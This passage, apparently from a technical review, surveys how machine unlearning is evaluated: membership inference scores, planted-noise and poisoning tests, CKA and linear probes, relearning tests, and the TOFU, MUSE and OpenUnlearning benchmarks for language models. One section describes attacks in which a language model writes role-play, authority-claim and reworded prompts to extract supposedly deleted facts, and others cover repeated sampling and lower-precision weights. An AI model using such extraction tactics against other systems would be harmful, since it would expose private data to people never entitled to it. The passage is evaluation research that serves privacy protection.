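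The mix of images in the forget set also affected the result. In a single run with SCRUB, the privacy test was right 54.5% of the time when the forget set had only vulnerable images, and 68.3% when it also had protected ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that the updates average over both kinds and so change the model too little for the vulnerable images. A real batch of deletion requests would probably also be mixed.

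### A score that is zero for retraining

An attack may not have exactly 50% accuracy even against a retrained model. For example, if the images in the forget set are easier than the never-seen images, an attack that treats high confidence as a sign of membership would do better than chance even though nothing had leaked. An approximate method can even appear to beat retraining on such a test.

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) removes this bias by running the test twice with the two groups swapped. Suppose groups X and Y contain the same number of images, and the attack calls 60% of X and 50% of Y "deleted" when given a retrained model. If X is the forget set, the attack's advantage is the difference, +10 percentage points. If Y is the forget set, the advantage is −10 points, because the retain set is unchanged and retraining produces the same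 distribution of models. The average is zero for any attack. If unlearning leaves a trace, the two advantages might instead be +30 and +10 points, which average 20.

The published score, called Unlearning Quality, is one minus the average advantage of the best attack, so retraining scores 1. Tu and colleagues also prove that for a method with an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ certificate, the advantage is at most

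$$2\left(1-\frac{2-2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right).$$

With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.1. When $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.1, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Tu and colleagues checked the relationship on models trained with differential privacy and found that scores fell as $\varepsilon$ rose. Their smallest $\varepsilon$ was 50, so these results agree with the direction of the theorem but do not test the bound.

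Without differential privacy, retraining scored 0.993 on CIFAR-10 and the best approximate method scored 0.888. The original model, with no unlearning, scored 0.587, so the best approximate method closed about three quarters of the gap between the original model and retraining. Methods that retrained or fine-tuned only the final layer scored slightly lower than the original model. Tu and colleagues attribute the original model's high score partly to weak attacks. Swapping the groups fixes the score for retraining at 1, but it doesn't help an attack detect traces that it would otherwise miss.

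### When an attack fails

As with estimates of $\varepsilon$, a good result may only mean that the test was weak. U-LiRA assumes that log-odds follow a bell curve, but unlearning can break this assumption. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned models' log-odds formed two peaks, with nearly the same mean and variance as the retrained models' log-odds. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while a version that fitted a flexible curve was right nearly 80% of the time. For one real CIFAR-10 image, fitting a flexible curve raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. RULI uses flexible curves for this reason.

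U-LiRA's strength also depends on how many models the tester trains. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026), which still treats U-LiRA as the strongest test of individual examples, uses 128 shadow models and 128 target models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny trained three shadow models, unlearned a class from each, and retrained three more for comparison. Three values are far too few to show the shape of a distribution. Still, the attack was right at least 67.7% of the time against every method in that comparison, which is good evidence of a trace.

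Naderloui and colleagues estimate that preparing 30 unlearned shadow models for each of 1,200 images with U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much computation as training one shadow model. With RULI, it takes 36 times as much. The tester must also know the training and unlearning procedures and have similar data. A model's owner has all this, but few outside attackers do. Hayes and colleagues defend these strong assumptions, arguing that a privacy test should come as close as possible to the best possible attack.

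### Planted data

A tester who puts corrupted examples into the training data knows in advance what trace to look for. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, train a model on partly corrupted data, then run an unlearning method with all the corrupted examples as the forget set. They measure the effect of the corruption before and after unlearning. Retraining without those examples would remove the effect completely.

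The mildest version adds random noise $\xi_z$ to each chosen image or text input $z$ and keeps a record of the noise. It has almost no effect on accuracy, but training leaves a slight dependence on it in the model. To detect this, the tester computes the gradient $g_z$ of the loss with respect to the clean input, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the loss, and compares its direction with the recorded noise:

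$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z, \xi_z\rangle}{\varepsilon_p\,\|g_z\|}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_p$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never trained on the noise, $I_z$ follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of zero. The target distribution is therefore known without retraining, so the test needs only one training run.

Suppose the average of $I_z$ is 0.4 after unlearning. This is a weak signal for a single image, since a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of never-seen noise would catch only 2.7% of the deleted images. But with 750 planted images, the average has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.4 is clear evidence that a trace remains.

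Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods with up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training run. Most did well on a standard membership test, but the planted-noise test showed that none had fully removed the deleted data. The noise test requires access to the model's gradients, and the tester has to plant the noise before training.

Another version uses corrupted images designed to lower accuracy on all test images. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs of unlearning or retraining.

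| | 750 corrupted images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted model, no unlearning | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Retraining | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that fine-tuning repaired most of the damage, but retraining was more accurate at every number of epochs they tried. Fine-tuning only the last layers left the model less accurate than it was before, and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing.

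Success on this kind of corruption did not carry over to others. Fine-tuning usually failed to remove the planted noise and also failed on corrupted images that make the model misclassify one chosen picture. Gradient ascent reduced both effects in the image classifier but not in a GPT-2 language model. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that includes wrong labels and hidden triggers, also found that results varied greatly with the type of corruption and the experimental setting.

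Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures, which they tested on simple linear models. Corrupted examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so a short unlearning run may not move the weights back. They also move the weights in directions that the clean data hardly affect, which is why fine-tuning left the 20 in the four-weight model. Corrupted data designed to cause large changes are therefore a harder test than most deletion requests. A method that fails on them may still handle ordinary photographs reasonably well. The random noise is a fairer guide to ordinary requests, because nobody designed it to change the model's behaviour.

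## What remains inside the network when outputs match

Most of the tests so far measure only a model's outputs. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features, which together form the image's representation. The final layer combines the features into the outputs, which are scores for each class. Two networks can give the same scores from different features.

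*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves with a simple construction that models with matching outputs can have different features. Suppose the final layer adds two features together, and a retrained model represents a deleted photograph as (3, 1), which gives a score of 4. An unlearned model that adds (−2, 2) to the features of every deleted photograph represents it as (1, 3), and the score is still 4. But someone who can see the features can subtract the second from the first, which gives 2 for the retrained model and −2 for the unlearned one. Real classifiers also allow such differences. ResNet-18, the network in most of the experiments below, turns 512 features into ten scores on CIFAR-10, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any score.

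### Centred kernel alignment

Comparing two networks feature by feature runs into the same problem as comparing weights, because swapping two hidden units changes the order of the features and nothing else. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing how each network relates the images to one another. The first step is to subtract each feature's average over all the images. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$, let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of their features in the first network (multiply matching features and add up the results), and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for the second network. Then

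$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

$K_{ij}$ is large when the first network gives the two images similar features, so the numerator is large when the same pairs have similar features in both networks. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for identical patterns.

Suppose each network has one feature. The first network gives four images the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the second gives them 3, 1, −1 and −3. Both give the first two images positive values and the last two negative values, but only the second network separates the images within each pair. The CKA is 64/(4 × 20) = 0.8. Doubling all the values in either network would not change the CKA.

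Subtracting the average removes any shift that is the same for every deleted image, so the unlearned model in the construction above would have a perfect CKA of 1 on the forget set despite the shift. Yong and colleagues therefore also measure how far and in which direction the average features move.

### Removing airplanes from CIFAR-10

Yong and colleagues removed the airplane class from ResNet-18 classifiers. To measure how much retrained models differ, they trained ten models on data without airplanes, each with a different seed, and kept one more retrained model as a control. Training the ten reference models took just under an hour on one graphics processor.

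The table gives each model's average CKA with the reference models. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the other data. Amnesiac was apparently not the version that subtracts stored updates, because its settings include five epochs of training.

| Model | Accuracy on airplanes | Accuracy on retained classes | CKA on airplanes | CKA on retained classes |
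|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Retrained control | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 |

Pairs of retrained models scored between 0.777 and 0.836 on airplanes. The control scored within this range, and all three unlearned models scored well below it. SCRUB scored lower than even the original model, which had undergone no unlearning. Two methods designed to change the representation, POUR-P and POUR-D, reached only about 0.63.

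On retained images, the original model's CKA of 0.916 is within the retrained range of 0.914 to 0.936. All three methods in the table lowered it, making the model's representation of these images less similar to a retrained model's than it was before unlearning. Accuracy on the retained classes barely reflects this, since it changed by only about a point.

SCRUB and SSD also moved the average features of retained images the wrong way. Yong and colleagues compared each method's movement with the movement caused by retraining, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions). The cosine was 0.543 for the control, 0.278 for Amnesiac, −0.280 for SCRUB and −0.336 for SSD. In a related measurement, SCRUB moved the average more than four times as far as retraining did.

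CKA is stronger evidence than cosine similarity, because a cosine is meaningful only if each feature plays roughly the same role in both networks. That is not generally true of networks trained from separate random weights, but these networks all started from weights pretrained on another set of photographs, which probably made their features more comparable. Yong and colleagues found similar mismatches with larger data sets and other architectures, but in those tests they used only one retrained model, so they had no range across retrained models for comparison.

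### Which class replaces the missing one

The outputs in this experiment did not fully match either. A membership inference attack scored 26.3% on the retrained control but 40.2% on SCRUB and about 4% to 5% on Amnesiac and SSD. Such differences are not visible in zero accuracy, which does not depend on which other classes the model assigns to the airplanes.

*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, bases a test on the choice of replacement class. For a remaining class such as trucks, the tester trains a simple classifier to separate trucks from the other remaining classes using only the model's truck score. The tester then runs the classifier on images of the removed class, such as automobiles, and counts how many pass as trucks. The tester repeats this for every remaining class on a few retrained models to find the class that the removed one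 most resembles, then compares the unlearned model's pass rate for that class with the retrained models' rate.

| Images that pass as the most similar class | Handwritten 8s as 3s | Automobiles as trucks | Beavers as shrews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.6% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 58.7% | 76.7% | 56.8% |
| SCRUB | 8.1% | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| SalUn | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| TREW | 71.3% | 83.6% | 71.4% |

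The retrained models' rates varied by only one or two points, so a tester could easily recognise the SCRUB and SalUn models as unlearned. A tester who knows which class is missing needs no images from the original training set. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, the attack still worked with a single retrained model that had been trained on other images of the remaining classes.

TREW, the method proposed in the same paper, trains the model towards an estimate of the retrained model's outputs. It first drops the removed class from the original model's probabilities and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose the original gives a photograph 95% for automobile, 3% for truck, 1.5% for ship and 0.5% for frog. Removing automobile leaves 60% for truck, 30% for ship and 10% for frog. Retrained models give the most similar class a larger share than this, so TREW then multiplies each probability by $e^{\beta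 s}$, where $s$ is the class's similarity to the removed one, and rescales again. With $\beta = 10$ and similarities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the estimate for truck rises to 93%.

TREW's outputs come much closer to a retrained model's, though U-LiRA still distinguished the two 71% of the time. TREW also changes the features: automobiles and trucks form separate clusters in a plot of the original model's features, but they are mixed together in the retrained model and after TREW.

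### Different features and leftover data

A representation can differ from a retrained model's without containing anything about the deleted data. UNSIR, another method that Yong and colleagues tested, had a CKA of 0.017 with the retrained models on airplanes, but this was because it had badly damaged the network, whose accuracy on the retained classes was only 27.6%. A network with random weights would probably also have a low CKA, though it would have learned nothing from any photograph. Low CKA is therefore good evidence that unlearning failed to match the retrained model, but weak evidence that the network still contains deleted information.

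Linear probes test more directly for information that survives unlearning. The tester freezes the network's earlier layers and trains a new final layer on all the data, including the removed class with its original labels. If the new layer can classify the removed class correctly, the features still separate that class from the others.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* used probes to show that several methods reach zero accuracy on a removed class because the final layer's weights for that class no longer line up with its features, which remain distinct. Applying the same methods to the final layer alone gave accuracy comparable to applying them to the whole network, on both removed and retained classes. A model can therefore appear to have forgotten a class even if its earlier layers have not changed.

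But a probe can succeed on a retrained model too. The table gives probe accuracy on one removed class. The first column is from Yong and colleagues, and the other two are from *An Illusion of Unlearning?*.

| Model | CIFAR-10 (Yong and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 45.1% | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 74.8% | 72.4% |

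Features learned from trucks and ships also help to recognise automobiles, so a new final layer can learn to identify automobiles from features learned without them. On CIFAR-100 the retrained model even scored higher than the original. SCRUB's 74.8% on CIFAR-10 is not by itself a sign of serious failure, because the retrained model scored 77.4%. Other methods did score higher than the retrained models they were compared with: SalUn's probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.6%, and Yong and colleagues found 70.2% for SSD and 74.7% for Amnesiac, against 45.1% for their retrained model.

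The two figures for retrained models on CIFAR-10 are far apart, perhaps because the researchers trained their probes differently. A probe result therefore needs a retrained control from the same experiment. Probes also measure something different from CKA, since SCRUB nearly matched the retrained model on Yong and colleagues' probe but was far from it on CKA.

The direction of the mismatch also gives evidence about its cause. Yong and colleagues measured the mismatch along the direction in which retraining moves the airplanes' average features, and compared it with the mismatch in other directions. For POUR-P and POUR-D, it was unusually large along the retraining direction, which fits the idea that these methods stopped partway. Amnesiac's features differed in nearly every direction, and SCRUB's mismatch was no more concentrated along the retraining direction than along random ones. Leftover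 structure plausibly explains the POUR methods' low CKA, but it doesn't explain every low CKA.

### What fast relearning can show

A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly on data related to the forget set and measures how quickly the removed ability returns. Tran and Woo justify it by analogy with transfer learning, in which a model pretrained on relevant data learns a new task faster than one that starts from random weights. They infer that a model which relearns deleted data quickly still contains its influence. Their measure, relearning convergence delay, adds up the model's excess error over the steps of relearning:

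$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\Phi(w_t) - \Phi(w_\infty)\big],$$

where $\Phi(w_t)$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps and $\Phi(w_\infty)$ is the error once relearning has finished.

The transfer-learning argument also explains why a retrained model may learn the removed class quickly, because the other classes it was trained on are relevant data. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of leftover influence only if the unlearned model relearns the class faster than a retrained model learns it.

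Tran and Woo try to maximize the delay, which can push a model past the retrained target. Suppose the one-weight model relearns the deleted 20 with a step size of 0.1. Over many steps, the total error is 400 for the original model, which starts at 8, and 711 for the retrained model, which starts at 4. A model that had over-forgotten and started at 0 would have a total of 1,111, the best score of the three, even though the retrained model is the target.

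Yong and colleagues included retrained models. They trained each model on five airplane photographs until it recognised at least 90% of the airplanes in the test set.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on retained classes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
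| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned airplanes sooner than the retrained models and lost less accuracy on the other classes. This is good evidence of leftover structure, though it comes from only a few runs. SCRUB also relearned airplanes quickly, but that is much weaker evidence. Its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero, so it may have been classifying nearly everything as an airplane.

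Amnesiac never reached 90% after relearning from five photographs, whereas most retrained models did, so it was harder to reteach than a model that had never seen an airplane. It looks like the best method when judged by relearning alone, but a probe trained on all the airplane images could still pick out most of them from its features. Its failure to relearn therefore did not mean that the class had disappeared.

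### Relearning beyond the retrained control

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested ten unlearning methods and a retrained control without using any photographs. They generated random lists of features and had the model's final layer classify them. For each remaining CIFAR-10 class, they kept the 500 lists that the model assigned to it most confidently and the 500 that it assigned least confidently. The least confident lists lie near the boundaries between classes, where a new region for the removed class might form, so they relabelled these lists as the removed class. They then retrained only the final layer on both groups.

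This worked on retrained models too. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, their accuracy on the removed class rose from zero to 32.7%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 95.2% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-100 the average rose to 46.7%, and one class reached 80%.

Five real photographs could be even more effective. With them, a larger network, ViT-B/16, retrained without one class of TinyImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes), recognised the missing class 84.6% of the time on average. The network's high accuracy suggests that it was pretrained on a bigger image collection, which may have included the missing class. If so, the retrained network is not a control entirely free of that class.

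To compare methods, Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery and damage in a relearning score:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}.$$

Here $R_f$ is the gain in accuracy on the removed class and $R_r$ is one minus the loss in accuracy on the remaining classes. The average retrained figures above give $R_f = 0.327$ and $R_r = 0.972$, for a score of 0.49. The excess is a model's score minus the retrained model's score for the same class.

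The averages below come from the published scores for each CIFAR-10 class. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set. DELETE trains the model towards the original model's outputs with the forgotten class left out, much like the simple rescaling that TREW improves on.

| Model | Average relearning score | Largest excess for any class |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.48 | – |
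| NegGrad+ | 0.37 | +0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.47 | +0.18 |
| SCRUB | 0.49 | +0.12 |
| SalUn | 0.82 | +0.55 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.95 | +0.77 |
| DELETE | 0.96 | +0.75 |

Dehghani and colleagues emphasise the largest excess to find the worst case. But with ten classes and some seed variation, the largest difference would probably be above zero even for a method that matched retraining. SCRUB's average is almost the same as the retrained models', so its +0.12 is weak evidence of leftover information. For SalUn, Bad Teacher and DELETE, the excess is too large and consistent to dismiss this way.

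SCRUB's good result did not hold on CIFAR-100, where the test raised its accuracy on removed classes to 75.0% on average, compared with 46.7% for retrained models. The result also depends on the type of relearning. When five CIFAR-100 classes were missing at once, relearning with random features recovered none of them in either DELETE or the retrained model. Relearning with five real photographs per class raised accuracy on those classes to 39.0% for DELETE and 8.2% for the retrained model.

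## Comparisons with retrained language models

Developers pretrain a large language model on trillions of tokens of text, and few could afford to repeat that for a deletion request. They also may not know which documents to leave out, since one fact can appear in many places. Benchmarks avoid both problems by controlling only the data used in fine-tuning, a short final stage of training. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on both the forget set and the retain set to produce the original model. They fine-tune another copy on the retain set alone and use it as the retrained model. The comparison is sound only if the forget set was also absent from the pretraining data.

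Benchmark designers try to choose data that the model did not see in pretraining. TOFU uses invented people. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC articles from after August 2023 with Llama 2, which was released earlier, and the Harry Potter books with a model that did not see them in pretraining.

Such a benchmark may be harder or easier than a real unlearning request. It puts the forget set at the end of training, where local methods usually worked most slowly in Yu and colleagues' experiments. But results on one data set suggest that facts learned in a short fine-tuning stage are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

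### TOFU and forget quality

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) has 4,000 questions, 20 about each of 200 authors invented by GPT-4. When GPT-4 was first allowed to choose the details, it gave many authors a birth year of 1975 and book titles with words like "echoes" and "shadows". A retrained model could have guessed such details from the authors in the retain set, so Maini and colleagues fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance. The standard forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

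Word overlap with the reference answers is a crude measure of what a model knows about these authors. Before any training on TOFU, Llama 2's answers already contained 36% of the reference wording, presumably because the answers repeat much of the question. Maini and colleagues therefore use the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to wrong and right answers. For a question $q$ it is

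$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of five wrong answers with similar wording, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that long answers are not penalized. For example, if the right answer to a question about an author's genre is historical fiction, with an average of 0.8 per token, and the wrong answers average 0.4, the truth ratio is 0.5. A model with no preference for the right answer would have a ratio of 1.

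Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over the whole forget set. For each model, one can plot the share of questions whose ratio lies below each possible value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest vertical gap $D$ between the two curves and calculates how often a gap of at least that size would arise if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. That probability, the p-value, is the forget quality. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

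$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions that each model answers.

With 400 questions, the original model scored about $10^{-19}$. Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, including gradient ascent, and none reached 0.05 on the 40-question set. Some methods reached 0.05 on the larger sets, but only after the models had become unusable.

### What a high p-value can miss

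A p-value below 0.05 is good evidence of a mismatch, but a high one only means that the test found no clear difference. The smallest gap that the test can detect at that level, found by setting $p = 0.05$ in the approximation, is about 0.30 with 40 questions and 0.10 with 400. Suppose that half of the retrained model's truth ratios lie below 0.7, compared with three quarters of the unlearned model's, and that this gap of 0.25 is the largest. With 40 questions, $p$ is 0.16 and the unlearned model passes. With 400 questions and the same gap, $p$ is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. *TULIP* (2026) still uses forget quality, including on a forget set of 20 questions about a sales contract, where the smallest detectable gap is about 0.43.

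The usual threshold is probably also too lenient. The test assumes that the two sets of ratios are independent, but both models answer the same questions. When Maini and colleagues compared retrained models with one another, they got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99, whereas independent samples would give p-values spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. A forget quality of 0.2 may therefore already indicate a mismatch.

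The test also ignores which question each ratio came from, so errors on different questions can cancel, as they can in accuracy gaps.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that forget quality also depends on the choice of reference answer. Gradient ascent on the 40-question set raised a Llama model's forget quality from about $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-5}$, yet the model still gave some of the original answers word for word. The score was far lower when Cho and colleagues used those original answers in the truth ratio instead of paraphrases, though the model clearly failed the test in both cases.

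Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE that uses the models' own answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from each model and calculate how probable the other model finds them:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right],$$

where $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the answer probabilities of the retrained and unlearned models. This is the KL divergence in both directions added together.

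One question is about the occupation of an invented author's father. A retrained model answered that he was a videographer about 30% of the time. Two other models retrained with different seeds gave that answer probabilities of about 6% and 0.2%, so the probability varies widely with the seed. But after NPO, the probability was about one in 80 billion. The NPO model mostly produced rambling text, and the gradient ascent model repeated the word "narratives".

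Cho and colleagues tested five methods, and all of them produced models that were further from a retrained model than retrained models with different seeds were from one another. Gradient ascent moved the model further away the longer it ran. Inverted hinge loss had nearly ideal forget quality on the 400-question set, yet the resulting model typically answered the question about the father by repeating the word "the". The truth ratio cannot detect this failure because it only measures the probabilities of prewritten answers.

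FADE also penalises a model for outputting "I don't know", because retrained models tend to output a guess instead. This penalty is correct when the aim is to match retraining, but many operators would probably prefer a refusal to a made-up answer.

### MUSE's privacy score

MUSE covers six properties: whether the model repeats deleted text, answers questions about it, reveals that it was in the training data, stays useful, and copes with large deletions and with repeated ones. The privacy score uses a membership inference attack based on the probabilities that a model gives to the words of a text. Let AUC be the chance that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar to the attack than a random text the model never saw. The score is

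$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}},$$

as a percentage. A retrained model scores zero by definition. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, close to guessing. A negative score means under-forgetting and a positive one means over-forgetting.

The table gives results on the news articles. The middle columns show how much of the reference answers the model reproduced. To protect performance on the retain set, one version of NPO adds the ordinary training loss, and the other adds a term that keeps outputs close to the original model's.

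| Model | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| NPO with training loss | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| NPO with original outputs | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |

Gradient ascent has by far the best privacy score of the three methods, but only because it ruined the model, which reproduced nothing from any reference answer. Both versions of NPO fail, one because it leaves the deleted articles almost as familiar to the model as before, and the other because it makes them so unfamiliar that an attacker could pick out nearly all of them.

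Lee, Huang and colleagues count any overlap below the retrained model's as a success. This criterion suits a publisher who wants the model to stop reproducing an article, but it does not penalize over-forgetting. They also ran four deletion requests in a row, and the models' performance on retained data tended to fall with each one.

### OpenUnlearning and the reliability of scores

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) put TOFU, MUSE and other tests into one software package, then checked how well 12 measures distinguished models trained on particular facts from models that weren't. They trained 30 models on the TOFU facts in various forms and 30 on similar data without those facts. A good measure should score every model in the first group above every model in the second. The truth ratio did best, correctly ranking 95% of random pairs with one model from each group, compared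 with 79% for simple word overlap.

The truth ratio did much worse on relearning. Dorna and colleagues took models that it classified as unlearned, trained them on the forget set again, and compared the change in their scores with that of a retrained model. The result would be 1 if the unlearned models regained the facts no faster than the retrained model learned them. It was 0.43, so many models that passed had kept something that helped them relearn. A score that is very good for identifying models that never saw the facts can therefore still misclassify models that an unlearning method has altered.

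Dorna and colleagues also ranked unlearning methods on TOFU. Gradient difference, in the table below, works like NegGrad+. RMU redirects the model's internal representations of the forget set.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
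| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO ranked first largely because it removed about as much knowledge as retraining did. But the retrained model scores only 0.58 overall, because the forgetting score keeps rising as a model loses more knowledge. A method that scored 0.6 for forgetting and 0.9 on the other two measures would get 0.77 overall and appear to beat the model it was supposed to match.

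### The Microsoft and University of Massachusetts study

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether models with high forget quality still reveal the deleted facts when asked misleading questions. They applied four methods to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using the 40-question forget set. One of the methods, AltPO, trains the model towards plausible alternative answers. A second language model then wrote misleading versions of each question, through tactics such as role play, claims of authority and rewording, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored how much of the reference answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attempt.

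| Model | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The last row is for the "unprotected base model", which Gupta and colleagues don't define but is presumably the model before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presents the findings as a gap between seeming to forget information and resisting attempts to recover it.

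The gap is probably real, but the percentages overstate it. Gupta and colleagues did not attack a retrained model, so we don't know how much of the 73% to 84% they could also have extracted from a model that never saw the facts. Their main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author with the surname Al-Kuwaiti. Shkabrii and colleagues' retrained model also got an author's birthplace right.

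Some of the answers counted as leaks were wrong. A SimNPO model described the same author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. The judge scored this answer 0.739, well above the threshold for a leak. A person checked ten of the responses and agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one correct disclosure.

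Other responses are much better evidence. One model output the name of the prize that an invented author had won, and another reproduced a long, distinctive sentence about an author's style almost exactly. A retrained model would be very unlikely to produce either. The forget-quality scores already required a retrained model, so attacking it with the same questions would have taken little extra work.

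Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced a far lower rate of leaks, 33 in 1,116 answers. But Gupta and colleagues measured these leaks by word overlap instead of with the judge, so the two rates are not comparable. All 33 leaks were in German, Spanish, French or Chinese. If the reference answers were in English, word overlap would have missed correct answers in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese script.

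### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks take the model's most probable next token at every step, so the same question always gets the same answer. Chatbots usually choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a user can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, measure the effect of repeated attempts. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the scores of $k$ random answers, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a full one, then

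$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right].$$

To estimate this when answers either leak or don't, a tester samples $n$ answers, counts the $c$ that leak, and calculates

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain at least one leak. If 4 answers out of 200 leak, the result is 2% for a single attempt but about 79% for 64 attempts.

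Reisizadeh and colleagues found that nearly all existing methods leaked sharply more as the number of attempts increased on TOFU, MUSE and a third benchmark. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, so a benchmark that scores only one answer per question may still identify the better method, even though it greatly underestimates how much that method leaks.

Repeated attempts also give a retrained model more chances to guess correctly. One news question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The retrained model's most probable answer was nonsense, but the most revealing of its 64 random answers gave the correct number, 669. The target for unlearning should therefore be the retrained model's leak rate over the same number of attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing answers to the forget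 set. It brought leaks on TOFU close to zero even with 128 attempts. This is excellent for secrecy but may well be over-forgetting, given how easy some of the questions are to guess.

### Small changes and relearning

Much weaker changes can also undo a good result. Dorna and colleagues cite Doshi and Stickland, who found that simple rewording raised the scores of unlearned models as much as tenfold. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that storing the weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, can bring back knowledge that was gone according to MUSE's privacy score. Lower precision adds no information, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

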